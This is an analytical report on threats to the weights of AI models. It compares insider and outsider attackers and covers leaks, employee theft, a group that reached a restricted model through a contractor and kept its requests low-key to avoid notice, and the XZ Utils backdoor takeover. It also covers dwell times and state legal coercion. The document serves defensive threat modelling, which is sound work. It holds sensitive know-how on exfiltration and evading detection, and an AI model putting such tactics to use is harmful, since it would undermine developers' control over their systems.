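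The cost falls on lopsided attackers, because one high score is enough to lift an attacker to a high level. All four attackers in the example have a 4 somewhere, so all four land in level 4. The engineer, with no budget and almost no skill, ends up beside the state service. This isn't a quirk of the four examples. Seven attributes with five possible scores make 78,125 possible profiles, and 79 percent of them contain at least one 4 and so go to the top. (That is a count of possible profiles, and says nothing about how many attackers have each one.)

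Overrating the engineer can waste a lot of money on defences against abilities the engineer doesn't have. A developer who puts the engineer in a top level that RAND considered out of reach might also conclude that no defence will work and give up, even though stopping one unskilled employee could be much easier than stopping a state.

Placing attackers by their general resemblance to a level, as the Sandia matrix does, leads to the opposite mistake. Among attackers who score the same on every attribute, the one most like the engineer scores 1 throughout. A defender who uses that match will prepare for an insider access of 1 when the engineer has a 4, and so will underrate the one attribute that makes the theft possible.

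Uneven caps can reduce the problem. If level 3 allows an insider access score of 4 but keeps every other cap at 3, the engineer drops from level 4 to level 3. RAND does something similar by putting insiders into OC3 along with professional criminals. But level 3 defences must then withstand an attacker with the engineer's access and the syndicate's skill and budget, a combination nobody in the example has. Level 4 must also allow full access, since its caps can't be lower than level 3's, although the state service scores only 3 for access. A developer who wants the guarantee has to pay for defences against these combinations or check which of them a real attacker could put together.

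## Can an unskilled insider outmatch a skilled outsider?

The disgruntled engineer in the invented example came last because the total counted access as just one of seven attributes. In a real theft, access can replace much of the skill, money and time an outsider would need. But an insider who takes a file doesn't necessarily profit from it, and the insiders in the public cases "outmatched" outsiders in quite different senses.

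### What access replaces

An outsider who wants a file from a company's network first has to find out where the file is stored. Employees who work with the file already know, and other employees can often look it up in internal documentation.

The outsider then has to get in, which an insider doesn't need to do. Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the American telecoms company's yearly study of data breaches, covers about 20,000 breaches that involved neither staff error nor misuse of access. Attackers started with a software flaw in 31 percent of them, phishing (a message that tricks somebody into giving them access) in 16 percent, the abuse of somebody's login details in 13 percent, and a made-up story, often told over the phone, in 6 percent.

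An outsider's first foothold is usually an ordinary account that can't open the most sensitive files, so the next step is to gain wider permissions, which is called privilege escalation. This step often doesn't require technical brilliance. According to the Center for Internet Security, in *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, 83 percent of the privilege escalation incidents in Verizon's data involved no software flaw. Attackers often relied on badly configured systems, excessive permissions or stolen logins. An insider whose job includes reading the weights skips this step too. Other insiders still need wider permissions, as the outsider does, but they start with some legitimate access.

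Finally, the outsider has to avoid detection while doing things no legitimate user would do. Verizon points out that insiders are hard to detect in real time because they often use access their employer gave them for their work. A researcher who opens a model's files during working hours looks the same to a monitoring system whether they are running an experiment or stealing the model.

An insider with access to the weights still has to get them out, which may be hard if the developer limits how much data can leave its network. Like any thief, the insider also needs the means to run the model, or somebody to pass it to. Access can replace nearly all of the hacking, but only for files the insider's job already lets them open.

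### Different kinds of insider

Malicious insiders take data on purpose, while careless insiders expose it by mistake or break a rule for convenience, for example by emailing files to a personal account so they can work from home. Departing employees can be either, but they have a deadline and often a new employer who would value what they know. Verizon says people who take data to a competitor or to their own new company are notoriously difficult to detect. It recommends reviewing the recent activity of anyone with access to the most sensitive data who resigns or loses their job, a simple check that caught numerous breaches in its dataset.

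Carelessness has already affected AI developers. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that an accidental data leak had revealed the existence of an unreleased Anthropic model. Revealing a model's existence is far less serious than losing its weights. A careless insider isn't really an attacker, but a mistake like this can reduce the skill an outsider needs.

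Insiders also differ in whom they work for. Verizon counts employees, contractors and interns as internal. It puts suppliers, hosting companies and outsourced IT support in a separate category of partners, and holds a partner responsible only if the partner started the incident. Former employees are external, so an engineer who leaves on Friday and logs in on Monday with a password that nobody cancelled is an outsider in the statistics.

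A developer can vet its own staff and watch how they use its systems, but it has much less control over the staff of a contractor, a cloud provider or a customer. The two best-known leaks of model weights came from outside the developer's workforce.

### Two leaks of model weights

Meta released LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and offered the weights to researchers it approved case by case. Within days, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread through the file-sharing network BitTorrent. CyberScoop, in *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, called it the most powerful language model then available to the public. The largest of the four versions had 65 billion parameters (the learned numbers), or roughly 130 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each.

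The usual account is that a person with approved access passed the model on. Meta was vaguer, acknowledging that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and defending its release strategy. US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta that June. In their letter, which appears in *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023) from Hawley's office, they described the protections around the release as "seemingly minimal" and asked how many researchers had received the weights and how Meta had vetted them.

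The person who leaked LLaMA obtained a complete set of weights without any hacking and then made them public. But this is weak evidence that an insider can outmatch a skilled outsider, because Meta had put few barriers in an outsider's way. An intelligence service that wanted the weights could probably have found a researcher to apply for them.

The second leak happened in January 2024, when a model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it came from his company. VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reports that he blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. The file was a quantised version, which stores each number less precisely to save space. It also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a copy but can't stop people from sharing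 it.

Mensch said Miqu was an old model, built on Meta's Llama 2, that Mistral had distributed "quite openly". The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reports that in early tests by users, Miqu still matched or beat Mistral's strongest open model in most comparisons, and that it ranked behind only GPT-4 on one benchmark.

The leaker here didn't work for Mistral, so Mistral's hiring checks would have made no difference. Whether this person outmatched a skilled outsider depends on whether that means obtaining the weights or gaining an advantage from them. The leaker obtained them with no apparent skill or budget, but there is no sign that the leaker profited, and most of the benefit went to strangers who downloaded the file.

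### Google's files and the limits of a successful theft

Linwei Ding's case is the best documented theft by an employee of a leading AI company, although he took documents, not weights. Google hired him as a software engineer in 2019, and his work gave him access to confidential information about the supercomputers it uses to train and run AI models. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, prosecutors said he uploaded files to a personal cloud account from 21 May 2022 until 2 May 2023. The first indictment cited more than 500 files and a later one more than 1,000. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages. The material covered chips, networking equipment and the software that makes thousands of chips work together.

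In December 2023, about a year and a half after the first upload and less than two weeks before he left Google, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer. By then he had joined investor meetings for one Chinese start-up and founded another, without telling Google about either. When he was in China promoting his company, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he would appear to be at the office, as Mint recounts in *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. This took planning but no skill at breaking into computers.

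In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft (US Department of Justice, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*). On 20 August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage counts but let the trade secret convictions stand (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). He found too little evidence that Ding, while taking the files, knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

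On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay a fine and about $189,000 in restitution. The fine is $2,500 according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). He is appealing, and the US State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

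Ding outmatched outsiders by obtaining, with almost no resources, information that a rival or a foreign agency would otherwise have had to extract from one of the best-defended companies in the world. He had much less success using it. His company told potential partners that it only had to "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform of ten thousand chips, but the documents didn't give it the chips, or the staff and money to run them. Even while upholding the theft convictions, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

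The case also provides little evidence about whether Ding could have taken a model. Two thousand pages of plain text take up a few megabytes, while the weights of a large model can be hundreds of thousands of times bigger, so uploading them would be much easier to notice. And permission to read design documents doesn't normally include permission to copy weights, so an employee in Ding's position might have needed to escalate privileges, as an outsider would.

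A more recent dispute shows how hard it can be to establish what a departing employee took. In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued Xuechen Li, one of its first engineers. xAI alleges that Li sold about $7 million of company shares, resigned three days later, and then admitted in writing, with a criminal lawyer present, that he had stolen secrets to take to OpenAI and tried to conceal the theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025). The law firm Beck Reed Riden reports in *Sarah Tishler Quoted in Ars Technica Article About xAI v. OpenAI Lawsuit* that the FBI is also investigating him.

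xAI brought a separate case against OpenAI and lost. In June 2026 a judge dismissed it permanently, because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced Li to disclose anything or that its engineers knew he might have done so, as Claims Journal reports in *Judge Dismisses Musk’s xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). That decision was about OpenAI's conduct and doesn't settle what Li took. If xAI's account is right, Li had the access to take its secrets, but nobody has shown that they reached a company able to use them.

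### Access through a contractor

In April 2026 a small group gained unauthorised use of Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because it is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Tom's Hardware, in *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, relays Bloomberg's account of how the group got in. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor and already had access to some of Anthropic's services. The group guessed where the model was hosted from the naming patterns Anthropic had used for earlier models. It had learned those patterns from an earlier hack of Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI.

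The contractor's access got the group in, but the group relied on data that outside hackers had stolen from another company to know where to look. The case is a poor example of an insider beating outsiders, since the group needed the work of both.

The group also got much less than the weights. Its members could send requests to Mythos, but the model stayed on systems where Anthropic could cut them off. They reportedly avoided cybersecurity requests and asked for things like simple websites so as not to attract attention. *Anthropic*, an article on the Greek news site Liberal.gr, quotes the company as saying that it was investigating possible access through a vendor's environment and had no indication of any effect on its internal systems. The contractor's employee outmatched other outsiders who wanted to try the model. That was a real failure of control, but it didn't let anybody run Mythos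 without Anthropic's restrictions.

### A junior airman with top-secret access

Governments have had the same problem for much longer. Jack Teixeira, a low-ranking member of the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a top-secret clearance for his job maintaining computer networks. He shared classified documents, including assessments of the war in Ukraine, with an online chat group. The FBI arrested him in April 2023, when he was 21. He pleaded guilty the next year, and a judge sentenced him to 15 years in prison.

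Teixeira could read those documents at his job, while Russian intelligence would have had to work very hard to get some of them. An Air Force investigation found that people in his unit had seen him looking at intelligence he didn't need for his job and hadn't properly reported it, so his success also depended on lax supervision. He doesn't seem to have wanted money or to have worked for a foreign government. An analyst who ranked threats to those documents by resources or motive would have put him near the bottom.

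### How often insiders cause breaches

Individual cases can't show how common insider theft is, and the best-known statistics need careful interpretation. The executive summary of Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries from October 2024 to November 2025. A breach means that data definitely reached an unauthorized person, so attempts and possible exposures don't count.

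Internal actors had a part in 12 percent of these breaches, but most of them hadn't stolen anything. Verizon counts 1,750 breaches from errors, such as sending data to the wrong person, and 766 from "privilege misuse", the unauthorised use of legitimate access. The motive for misuse was convenience in 60 percent of cases, money in 33 percent and espionage in 4 percent. If those proportions hold for all 766, people with motives other than convenience caused about 300 breaches, a little over 1 percent of the total. This estimate is rough, and Verizon breaks down the culprits' jobs for only 89 misuse breaches, of which ordinary users caused 54 percent.

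The insider share has also moved around a great deal in three years.

| Edition of Verizon's report | Breaches with internal actors | Breaches from errors | Breaches from privilege misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 35% | 25% | 8% |
| 2025 | 18% | 12% | 7% |
| 2026 | 12% | 8% | 3% |

Errors account for most of the fall in the insiders' share of breaches, so it is unlikely that employees became three times more trustworthy in two years. Even in 2024, errors made up 73 percent of internal breaches, according to ASIS International's *Verizon DBIR Compromised*. The mix of organisations that contribute data also changes every year, and for the 2026 edition Verizon collected more data in bulk on ransomware and on large extortion and espionage campaigns. Outsiders run most of those, so adding them lowers the insiders' share even if the number of insider breaches stays the same. Verizon attributes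 part of the fall in misuse to changes in which organisations contribute and how well they can detect malicious insiders.

These figures are a reasonable basis for an average company to worry mainly about outsiders, but they are weaker evidence that AI developers should do the same. They count how many breaches each group causes, and there are vastly more people outside any company than inside it, so they don't show how likely one determined insider is to succeed compared with one determined outsider. They also cover every industry, and the results differ between them. Internal actors appear in 5 percent of breaches in manufacturing and 22 percent in education, and Verizon gives no separate figure for AI developers.

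### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Legitimate access was the route in both the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, but this doesn't show that insiders are the main danger to weights. We know about these leaks because the leakers posted the files in public. An intelligence service that copied a model would keep quiet, and the developer might never find out. Known leaks will therefore overrepresent people who wanted to share a model rather than keep it for themselves.

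Criminal cases have a different bias, because they include only insiders who were caught, and those insiders were probably clumsier than the ones who got away. Ding left a year of uploads in an account under his own name. A more careful employee with the same access might have been harder to catch, so his case may understate what insiders can do.

Insiders are still at a disadvantage in being easy to identify. A company knows its employees' names and addresses and can search its records once it becomes suspicious, whereas a hacker in another country may never face arrest. The risk of being caught must deter many insiders, but only if they expect somebody to look. Even then, an arrest does little for the developer if the weights have already reached somebody else.

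Whether an unskilled insider can outmatch a skilled outsider depends mostly on the insider's permissions. An insider who can copy the weights on their own, as part of their normal work, probably has a better chance than a professional team with no access. An insider who can only read design documents or send requests to the model has a useful start but still needs skill or help. A developer can count how many people, including those at contractors and customers, could copy the weights without a second person's approval, even though it can't know how many of its staff are disloyal.

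## What do patience and persistence add to skill and money?

An attacker with no access to a developer's systems can persist in trying to break in, which gives it more chances to succeed. It can also be patient and spend years gaining somebody's trust, which can give it access that money alone might not buy.

### How repeated attempts add up

Suppose each attempt to break in has a 5 percent chance of success, regardless of how earlier attempts went. The chance of failing *n* times in a row is 0.95^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95^n. This is 40 percent after 10 attempts and 92 percent after 50. An attacker who can make 14 attempts has slightly better odds than a more skilled attacker who has a 50 percent chance of success but only one attempt.

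Each of RAND's feasibility scores covers a single operation, so a developer should consider repeated attempts when reading them. The lowest score covers chances of success up to 20 percent. At 20 percent, an attacker who carried out five independent operations would have a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

But real attempts aren't independent. A failed attempt may alert the defender, who then fixes the flaw or removes the intruder. Attempts can also fail for the same reason. If the weights sit on a system that the attacker's method can't reach, repeating the method won't help. The invented cases below all assume a 5 percent chance of success on the first try.

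| Assumption | 10 tries | 50 tries | Unlimited tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 40% | 92% | Almost certain |
| The chance falls by a tenth after each failure | 28% | 40% | 40% |
| Each failure carries a 10% risk of ending the campaign | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| Only one target in ten is vulnerable, and each try against it works half the time | 10% | 10% | 10% |

In the second and third cases, most of the benefit comes from the first ten tries, so an attacker willing to make fifty is only somewhat more dangerous than one willing to make ten. In the last case, ten tries are more than enough to find out whether the target is vulnerable.

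Attackers also learn from their failures, which raises their odds again, and they can change targets. An attacker who would accept any of several leading models can try each developer in turn, and one developer's fixes don't automatically protect the others. RAND quotes the security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker, "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is everything an attacker can reach and try to exploit. Dowd means that someone who keeps looking will find a flaw in it, so a developer should leave less to attack.

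### How "Jia Tan" took over XZ Utils

The best-documented example of patience is the attack on XZ Utils, free software for compressing files. Many versions of the Linux operating system use its code library, liblzma. For years Lasse Collin maintained the project alone in his own time, as LWN explains in *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure*.

The attacker's real target was OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH doesn't use liblzma itself, but Debian, Fedora and several other Linux distributions had modified it in a way that loaded the library. Taking over a small compression project could therefore give the attacker control of many servers.

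Russ Cox's *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) starts on 29 October 2021, when somebody using the name Jia Tan sent the first of several harmless patches (proposed changes) to the project's mailing list. In April 2022 an account called "Jigar Kumar" began to complain that Collin was slow to accept the patches, although he had already accepted four. "Dennis Ens" joined in the next month. Collin replied that he had long-term mental health problems and that the project was an unpaid hobby. Kumar insisted that the project needed a new maintainer, and Ens suggested that Collin hand over part of the work. At the end of June, Collin wrote that Jia Tan was practically a co-maintainer already.

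Cox thinks the complaining accounts were probably fakes, because many of their email addresses had never appeared anywhere else online, even in stolen data. *Closing the Chain* (2025) also treats Kumar and Ens as suspected fake accounts. In *Wolves in the Repository* (2025), Przymus and Durieux counted eight new people on the mailing list during this phase, six of whom were active only then. They found no direct links between such accounts and the attacker.

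Jia Tan gained control gradually. From November 2022, bug reports went to both maintainers. By the end of December, Jia Tan could add changes without going through Collin. Cox dates Jia Tan's first release to March 2023, while Przymus and Durieux date it three months earlier. In March, Jia Tan also arranged to receive the bug reports from Google's automated testing service. In June, "Hans Jansen" contributed a speed improvement that later gave the backdoor a way in. It could have been innocent, but Jansen's only other appearance online was in 2024, when he returned to promote the infected version.

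In February 2024 Jia Tan hid malicious code among the project's test files, where unreadable data looks normal, and released version 5.6.0. The part that activated the code was in the downloadable package but not in the public source code that other developers would normally review. On an affected server, anyone with the attacker's private key could run commands without logging in.

After more than two years of preparation, the attacker had to hurry. On 29 February, another developer proposed a change to other Linux software that would have stopped OpenSSH from loading liblzma, apparently as part of routine work to reduce dependencies. In early March, testing tools began reporting errors in the infected library. Jia Tan released a corrected version on 9 March, and both Jia Tan and Jansen pressed Linux distributions to adopt the new releases.

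### Half a second

In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Andres Freund (2024) describes how he found the backdoor. Freund is a database developer at Microsoft and says he is not a security researcher. Over several weeks he had noticed that remote logins on test versions of Debian used too much processor time, and he had seen some of the errors from the testing tools. He measured a failed login at 0.807 seconds with the infected library and 0.299 without it. He traced the delay to liblzma, privately alerted Debian and other distributions on 28 March, and published a warning the next day.

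The infected versions had mostly reached pre-release software, such as the Fedora 40 beta, and Przymus and Durieux know of no case in which anyone used the backdoor. They think the attacker was aiming for version 9.4 of Red Hat's Linux distribution, which came out a month later.

Przymus and Durieux later examined a dataset including 1,020 recorded changes to the project's files. They report that only eight changes contained malicious code, all from 2024. Most of Jia Tan's contributions were to documentation and translations, which built credibility without attracting much scrutiny. Przymus and Durieux put the operation's length at 2.6 years, though the dates they give, October 2021 to March 2024, make it about 2.4.

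Jia Tan gained an insider's access through patience. According to *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* (2026), which uses XZ as a test case for its own security design, Jia Tan could sign the malicious release with a genuine, trusted key, and the project didn't require a second person to approve the release. A brilliant hacker with no history on the project would have had to steal that key or deceive its owner.

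### What the operation might have cost

Nobody has published the attacker's budget, but we can roughly estimate the labour. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) counts over 500 patches by Jia Tan across several projects, or about 17 a month over 29 months. That could be full-time or part-time work. Part-time work is more plausible if Jia Tan used automatic tools for the translations, as Przymus and Durieux suspect. The estimates below assume that one person ran the Jia Tan account, another wrote the backdoor, and a third ran the other accounts, though one person could have done all three jobs.

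| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the Jia Tan account | Half-time for 29 months | Full-time for 29 months | Full-time for 29 months |
| Writing the backdoor | Six months | One year | Full-time for 29 months |
| Running the other accounts | A tenth of one person's time | A quarter of one person's time | Full-time for 29 months |
| Total labour | About 2 person-years | About 4 person-years | About 7 person-years |
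| Pay and overheads per person-year | $100,000 | $150,000 | $250,000 |
| Total cost | About $200,000 | About $600,000 | About $1.8 million |

The pay figures are guesses. A volunteer would have cost nothing, and an AI agent could now write the complaining emails for very little. But the estimate covers only one project, and if the attacker ran ten in the hope that one would work, the middle figure rises to $6 million.

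This combination doesn't fit any one of RAND's categories. The operation belongs in OC3 by money and staff, since the low and middle estimates fit within OC3's budget of up to $1 million and even three people are far fewer than OC3's ten. But OC3 allows only several months and OC4 a year, so the operation's length puts it in OC5, the first category that allows years, which has 1,000 people and up to $1 billion.

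Ten people working for five months would provide about as much labour as the middle estimate, so OC3's syndicate would have had enough people for the work. It probably couldn't have finished in that time, because Collin needed to see somebody behave reliably for a long while before he would trust them with the project, and adding staff doesn't speed that up much.

Waiting adds risk as well as salary costs, because something may spoil the plan before it succeeds. If there is a 3 percent chance of this each month, a 29-month project has a 41 percent chance of finishing. The proposed change to Linux nearly spoiled the plan of Jia Tan, who had no control over it. With model weights, today's best model may also be outdated by the time the attacker gets in. A patient attacker therefore has to target the developer and take whichever model the developer has at that point.

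### Who was behind it

Two and a half years later, the attacker is still publicly known only by the pseudonym Jia Tan, which *Federated Trust for Embodied Robot Capability Marketplaces* used in September 2026. Soon after the discovery, *How the XZ backdoor works* (Alden, 2024) described the name as a probable alias for "person or persons unknown". The security writer Bruce Schneier was more confident, and argued in Schneier on Security's *XZ Utils Backdoor* (2024) that the sophistication of both the code and the takeover pointed strongly to a state.

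That inference is reasonable but far from conclusive. It relies partly on the assumption that only states are this patient, so we can't use the case as independent evidence for that assumption.

One news outlet has reported a claim of responsibility. King, in *Chinese Government official’s son gloats about multi-year hack targeting Australian intelligence agencies*, describes private chat messages in which a Chinese citizen, apparently linked to a state-sponsored hacking group, said he led the attack with two accomplices, one who ran the account and one who wrote the backdoor. This would fit the three-person estimate, but it is weak evidence because the claim is unconfirmed, he made it two days after Freund had published the main technical details, and hackers have reasons to boast about a famous attack.

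### How long intruders stay hidden

XZ is a single case, but security companies measure how long intruders go undetected, which they call *dwell time*. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on investigations carried out in 2025 by Mandiant, a security company owned by Google. The median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. It was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

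The longest stays involved BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that intruders install on network equipment and other devices that can't run ordinary security software. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) found that the intruders remained undetected for 393 days on average, and attributed the activity to suspected China-linked groups whose victims included law firms and technology companies. Mandiant repeats the figure in its 2026 report, but this is the same company's estimate, not an independent check. A few very long intrusions can also pull up an average, so we shouldn't compare this one directly with the medians.

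These intruders were persistent as well as patient. They typically worked through one infected device and kept two or more others as backups. In one case they installed a new copy of BRICKSTORM after the victim had begun investigating, and set it to stay silent until a date months in the future. Yoder and colleagues never saw the group reuse a malware sample or a control domain (the internet address that an infected device contacts for instructions) with another victim. This makes attempts on different victims closer to independent, because what one victim discovers is less useful to the next in detecting the group.

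A long stay in a network can also strengthen an attacker's other attributes. Yoder and colleagues suggest that data from the technology companies could help the group find new zero-days, and that access to service providers could help it reach their customers. RAND warns developers to assume that an attacker may have spent more time studying a system than the people who built it have. An intruder with a year could copy the weights slowly enough to stay under a limit on outgoing data.

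Long intrusions are also harder to investigate. Many companies keep system logs for only 90 days, so by the time they find an intruder who has been there for a year, they have already deleted the record of how the intruder got in.

But dwell time is only a rough measure of patience. It depends on how well the intruder hides and how closely the victim looks, and it leaves out preparation, so most of Jia Tan's 29 months wouldn't count. It also depends on what the attacker wants. In 44 percent of ransomware cases, the victim learned of the attack from the attackers, who have to make contact to demand money. The figures also cover only intrusions that someone eventually found, so they leave out the most successful spies.

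### Does patience come with money?

States have clear advantages in long projects. They can pay salaries for years without any income, replace people who leave, and keep going even if most of their projects fail. A criminal group usually needs money sooner, and its members may get arrested or fall out in the meantime. The dwell times fit this pattern, since the spies stayed much longer than the typical intruder. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) also reports that criminals work for immediate impact and espionage groups for long-term access. In cases where one criminal group broke in and passed the access to another, the median time to the hand-off was 22 seconds, down from more than eight hours in 2022.

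But this is better evidence of a link between patience and goals than between patience and money. A ransomware group with millions of dollars may still be in a hurry, because it makes more by attacking another company than by waiting. So attackers with a large budget and little patience are fairly easy to find.

The opposite combination, great patience and little money, would be a bigger problem for a single scale, because a ranking by resources would put such an attacker near the bottom. One could certainly exist, since Collin maintained XZ Utils for many years without pay, and someone with a grudge or an ideology might put in similar hours. North Korea's IT workers cover the cost another way, through wages from the companies they infiltrate, though they also have a state's backing.

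We can't tell from XZ whether such attackers are common, because we don't know who was behind it. If it was a lone developer, XZ is an example of patience without resources, but if it was a state, the case fits the view that the two go together, although the operation may have cost less than many criminal ones. Either way, it shows that an attacker can prepare for years without anything like OC5's budget.

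We also can't infer much from the outcome about how often such attempts succeed. Jia Tan spent 29 months on a single attempt, which failed because one engineer investigated a half-second delay. Schneier believes similar operations have succeeded unnoticed. If he is right, patient attackers are more common than the public cases suggest, and we know even less about who they are and what they can afford.

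## What can law and physical force obtain without hacking?

A state with authority over an AI developer can order the company to cooperate, so it may not need to spend years earning somebody's trust. A criminal can threaten an employee. Both can get around strong encryption with very little technical skill if they can reach the right people or machines.

### Why a state can be strong at home and weak abroad

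A legal order works because the person who receives it has something to lose. A court can fine a company that keeps money in the country, and the police can arrest a manager who lives there. Neither has to find a flaw in the company's software. A court has little power over a company with no staff, property or customers in its territory, and usually has to ask another government for help.

A developer's exposure to a particular state therefore depends largely on what it has there.

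| What the developer has in the country | What the state can act on |
|---|---|
| Headquarters | The company itself, through orders, fines and arrests of executives |
| A data centre with a copy of the weights | The machines and their local operator, even if headquarters refuses to cooperate |
| One remote employee | That person, their devices and their family |
| Customers only | The company's sales, through fines or a ban |
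| Nothing | Very little by law, so it must ask other governments or spy |

Employees who travel can also bring a company's data within another state's reach. RAND gives the example of Sidd Bikkannavar, who worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. US border officers detained him on his return from Chile and pressured him to let them search his NASA phone. RAND also cites news reports of suspicions that someone copied the laptop of Carlos Gutierrez, then US commerce secretary, during a 2007 trip to China.

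### Orders to hand over data or keys

In 2013 the FBI wanted to monitor the email account of Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents from the US National Security Agency. He used Lavabit, a small encrypted email service in Texas. American courts can order a provider to supply "all information, facilities, and technical assistance necessary" to record whom a customer is communicating with. Prosecutors argued that this included Lavabit's private encryption keys, which protected the traffic of all its roughly 400,000 customers. They also obtained a search warrant for the keys.

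Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, first handed over the keys as 11 pages of tiny print. The judge fined him $5,000 a day until he supplied them in electronic form. Levison gave in after two days and shut down the service. An appeals court upheld the contempt ruling in 2014, mainly because he hadn't raised his best arguments in the lower court.

The FBI used a court order to get the encryption keys of Lavabit, an email service, so it didn't have to break the encryption. Lavabit's owner, Ladar Levison, could still limit the damage by shutting the service down, because the keys were useful mainly for reading future traffic. A developer that had handed over a model's weights couldn't limit the damage by shutting down.

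### Orders to change a product

A company can't comply with an order for encryption keys it doesn't have. Apple is in this position with Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most of what a customer stores in iCloud so that only the customer can read it.

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government order a company to change its product. A "technical capability notice" can require an operator to remove "electronic protection" that it has applied. A senior judge has to approve the notice, and the company may not reveal it without permission. The government can also send one to a company outside the United Kingdom.

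Apple received such a notice in January 2025. The Washington Post reported the next month that the notice covered customers worldwide. Apple stopped offering the setting to new British customers and challenged the notice before a tribunal. In August the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. But by October the press was reporting a second notice, limited to British customers' data.

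Britain had claimed worldwide powers, but its leverage over Apple came from Apple's business in Britain, and the US government objected. The Act covers communications and their associated data, so it isn't an obvious route to model weights. If a state had a similar power over AI companies, it could order a developer to redesign a system built so that nobody could export the weights.

### General duties to assist intelligence work

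Lavabit and Apple each received a specific order that they could challenge. Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law instead places a standing duty on every organisation and citizen to "support, assist and cooperate with" state intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep what they know about it secret. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that help.

People disagree about how far the duty goes. In 2020 the US Federal Communications Commission cited it as a reason to designate the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE as threats to national security. Huawei denies that Chinese law could force it to put backdoors in its products, and defenders of the law point to Article 8, which requires intelligence work to respect people's rights. There is no well-documented public case of an agency using Article 7 to obtain a company's technology, although the duty of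 secrecy would make one hard to find. The law's exact wording may matter less than whether a company could refuse a request and win in court.

Article 7 gives Chinese agencies a legal basis for demanding help from people and companies within China's reach, so a developer should take it into account when choosing suppliers or data centres. It is a poor guide, however, to whether a particular engineer would cooperate. The United States has a narrower equivalent in Section 702 of its Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets the government direct communications providers to help it monitor foreigners abroad.

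### Duties to report software flaws

Legal reach can also make a state better at hacking. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report security flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. The rules also restrict publishing a flaw before a fix is ready, or sharing it with foreign organisations other than the product's maker.

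In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in a huge amount of software, and reported it to the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains the tool. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. According to RAND, the flaw had existed for close to a decade, and 11 percent of projects written in Java were still vulnerable in 2024.

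A state that learns of a flaw before a fix is available could use it as a zero-day without having found it. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the reporting rules had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more zero-days. That is plausible, but the timing alone doesn't show that the rules caused the increase. If Microsoft is right, jurisdiction over skilled people can partly replace an agency's own research, so the two attributes are less separate than their definitions suggest.

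### What the US government demanded from Anthropic

In 2026 the US government used or threatened several legal powers against the AI developer Anthropic. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using the company's Claude models since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) recounts that the Pentagon then insisted on a contract allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

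On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the president make companies accept and fulfil contracts for national defence. The court pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential.

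Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, though some had six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during that period. Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop doing any business with Anthropic.

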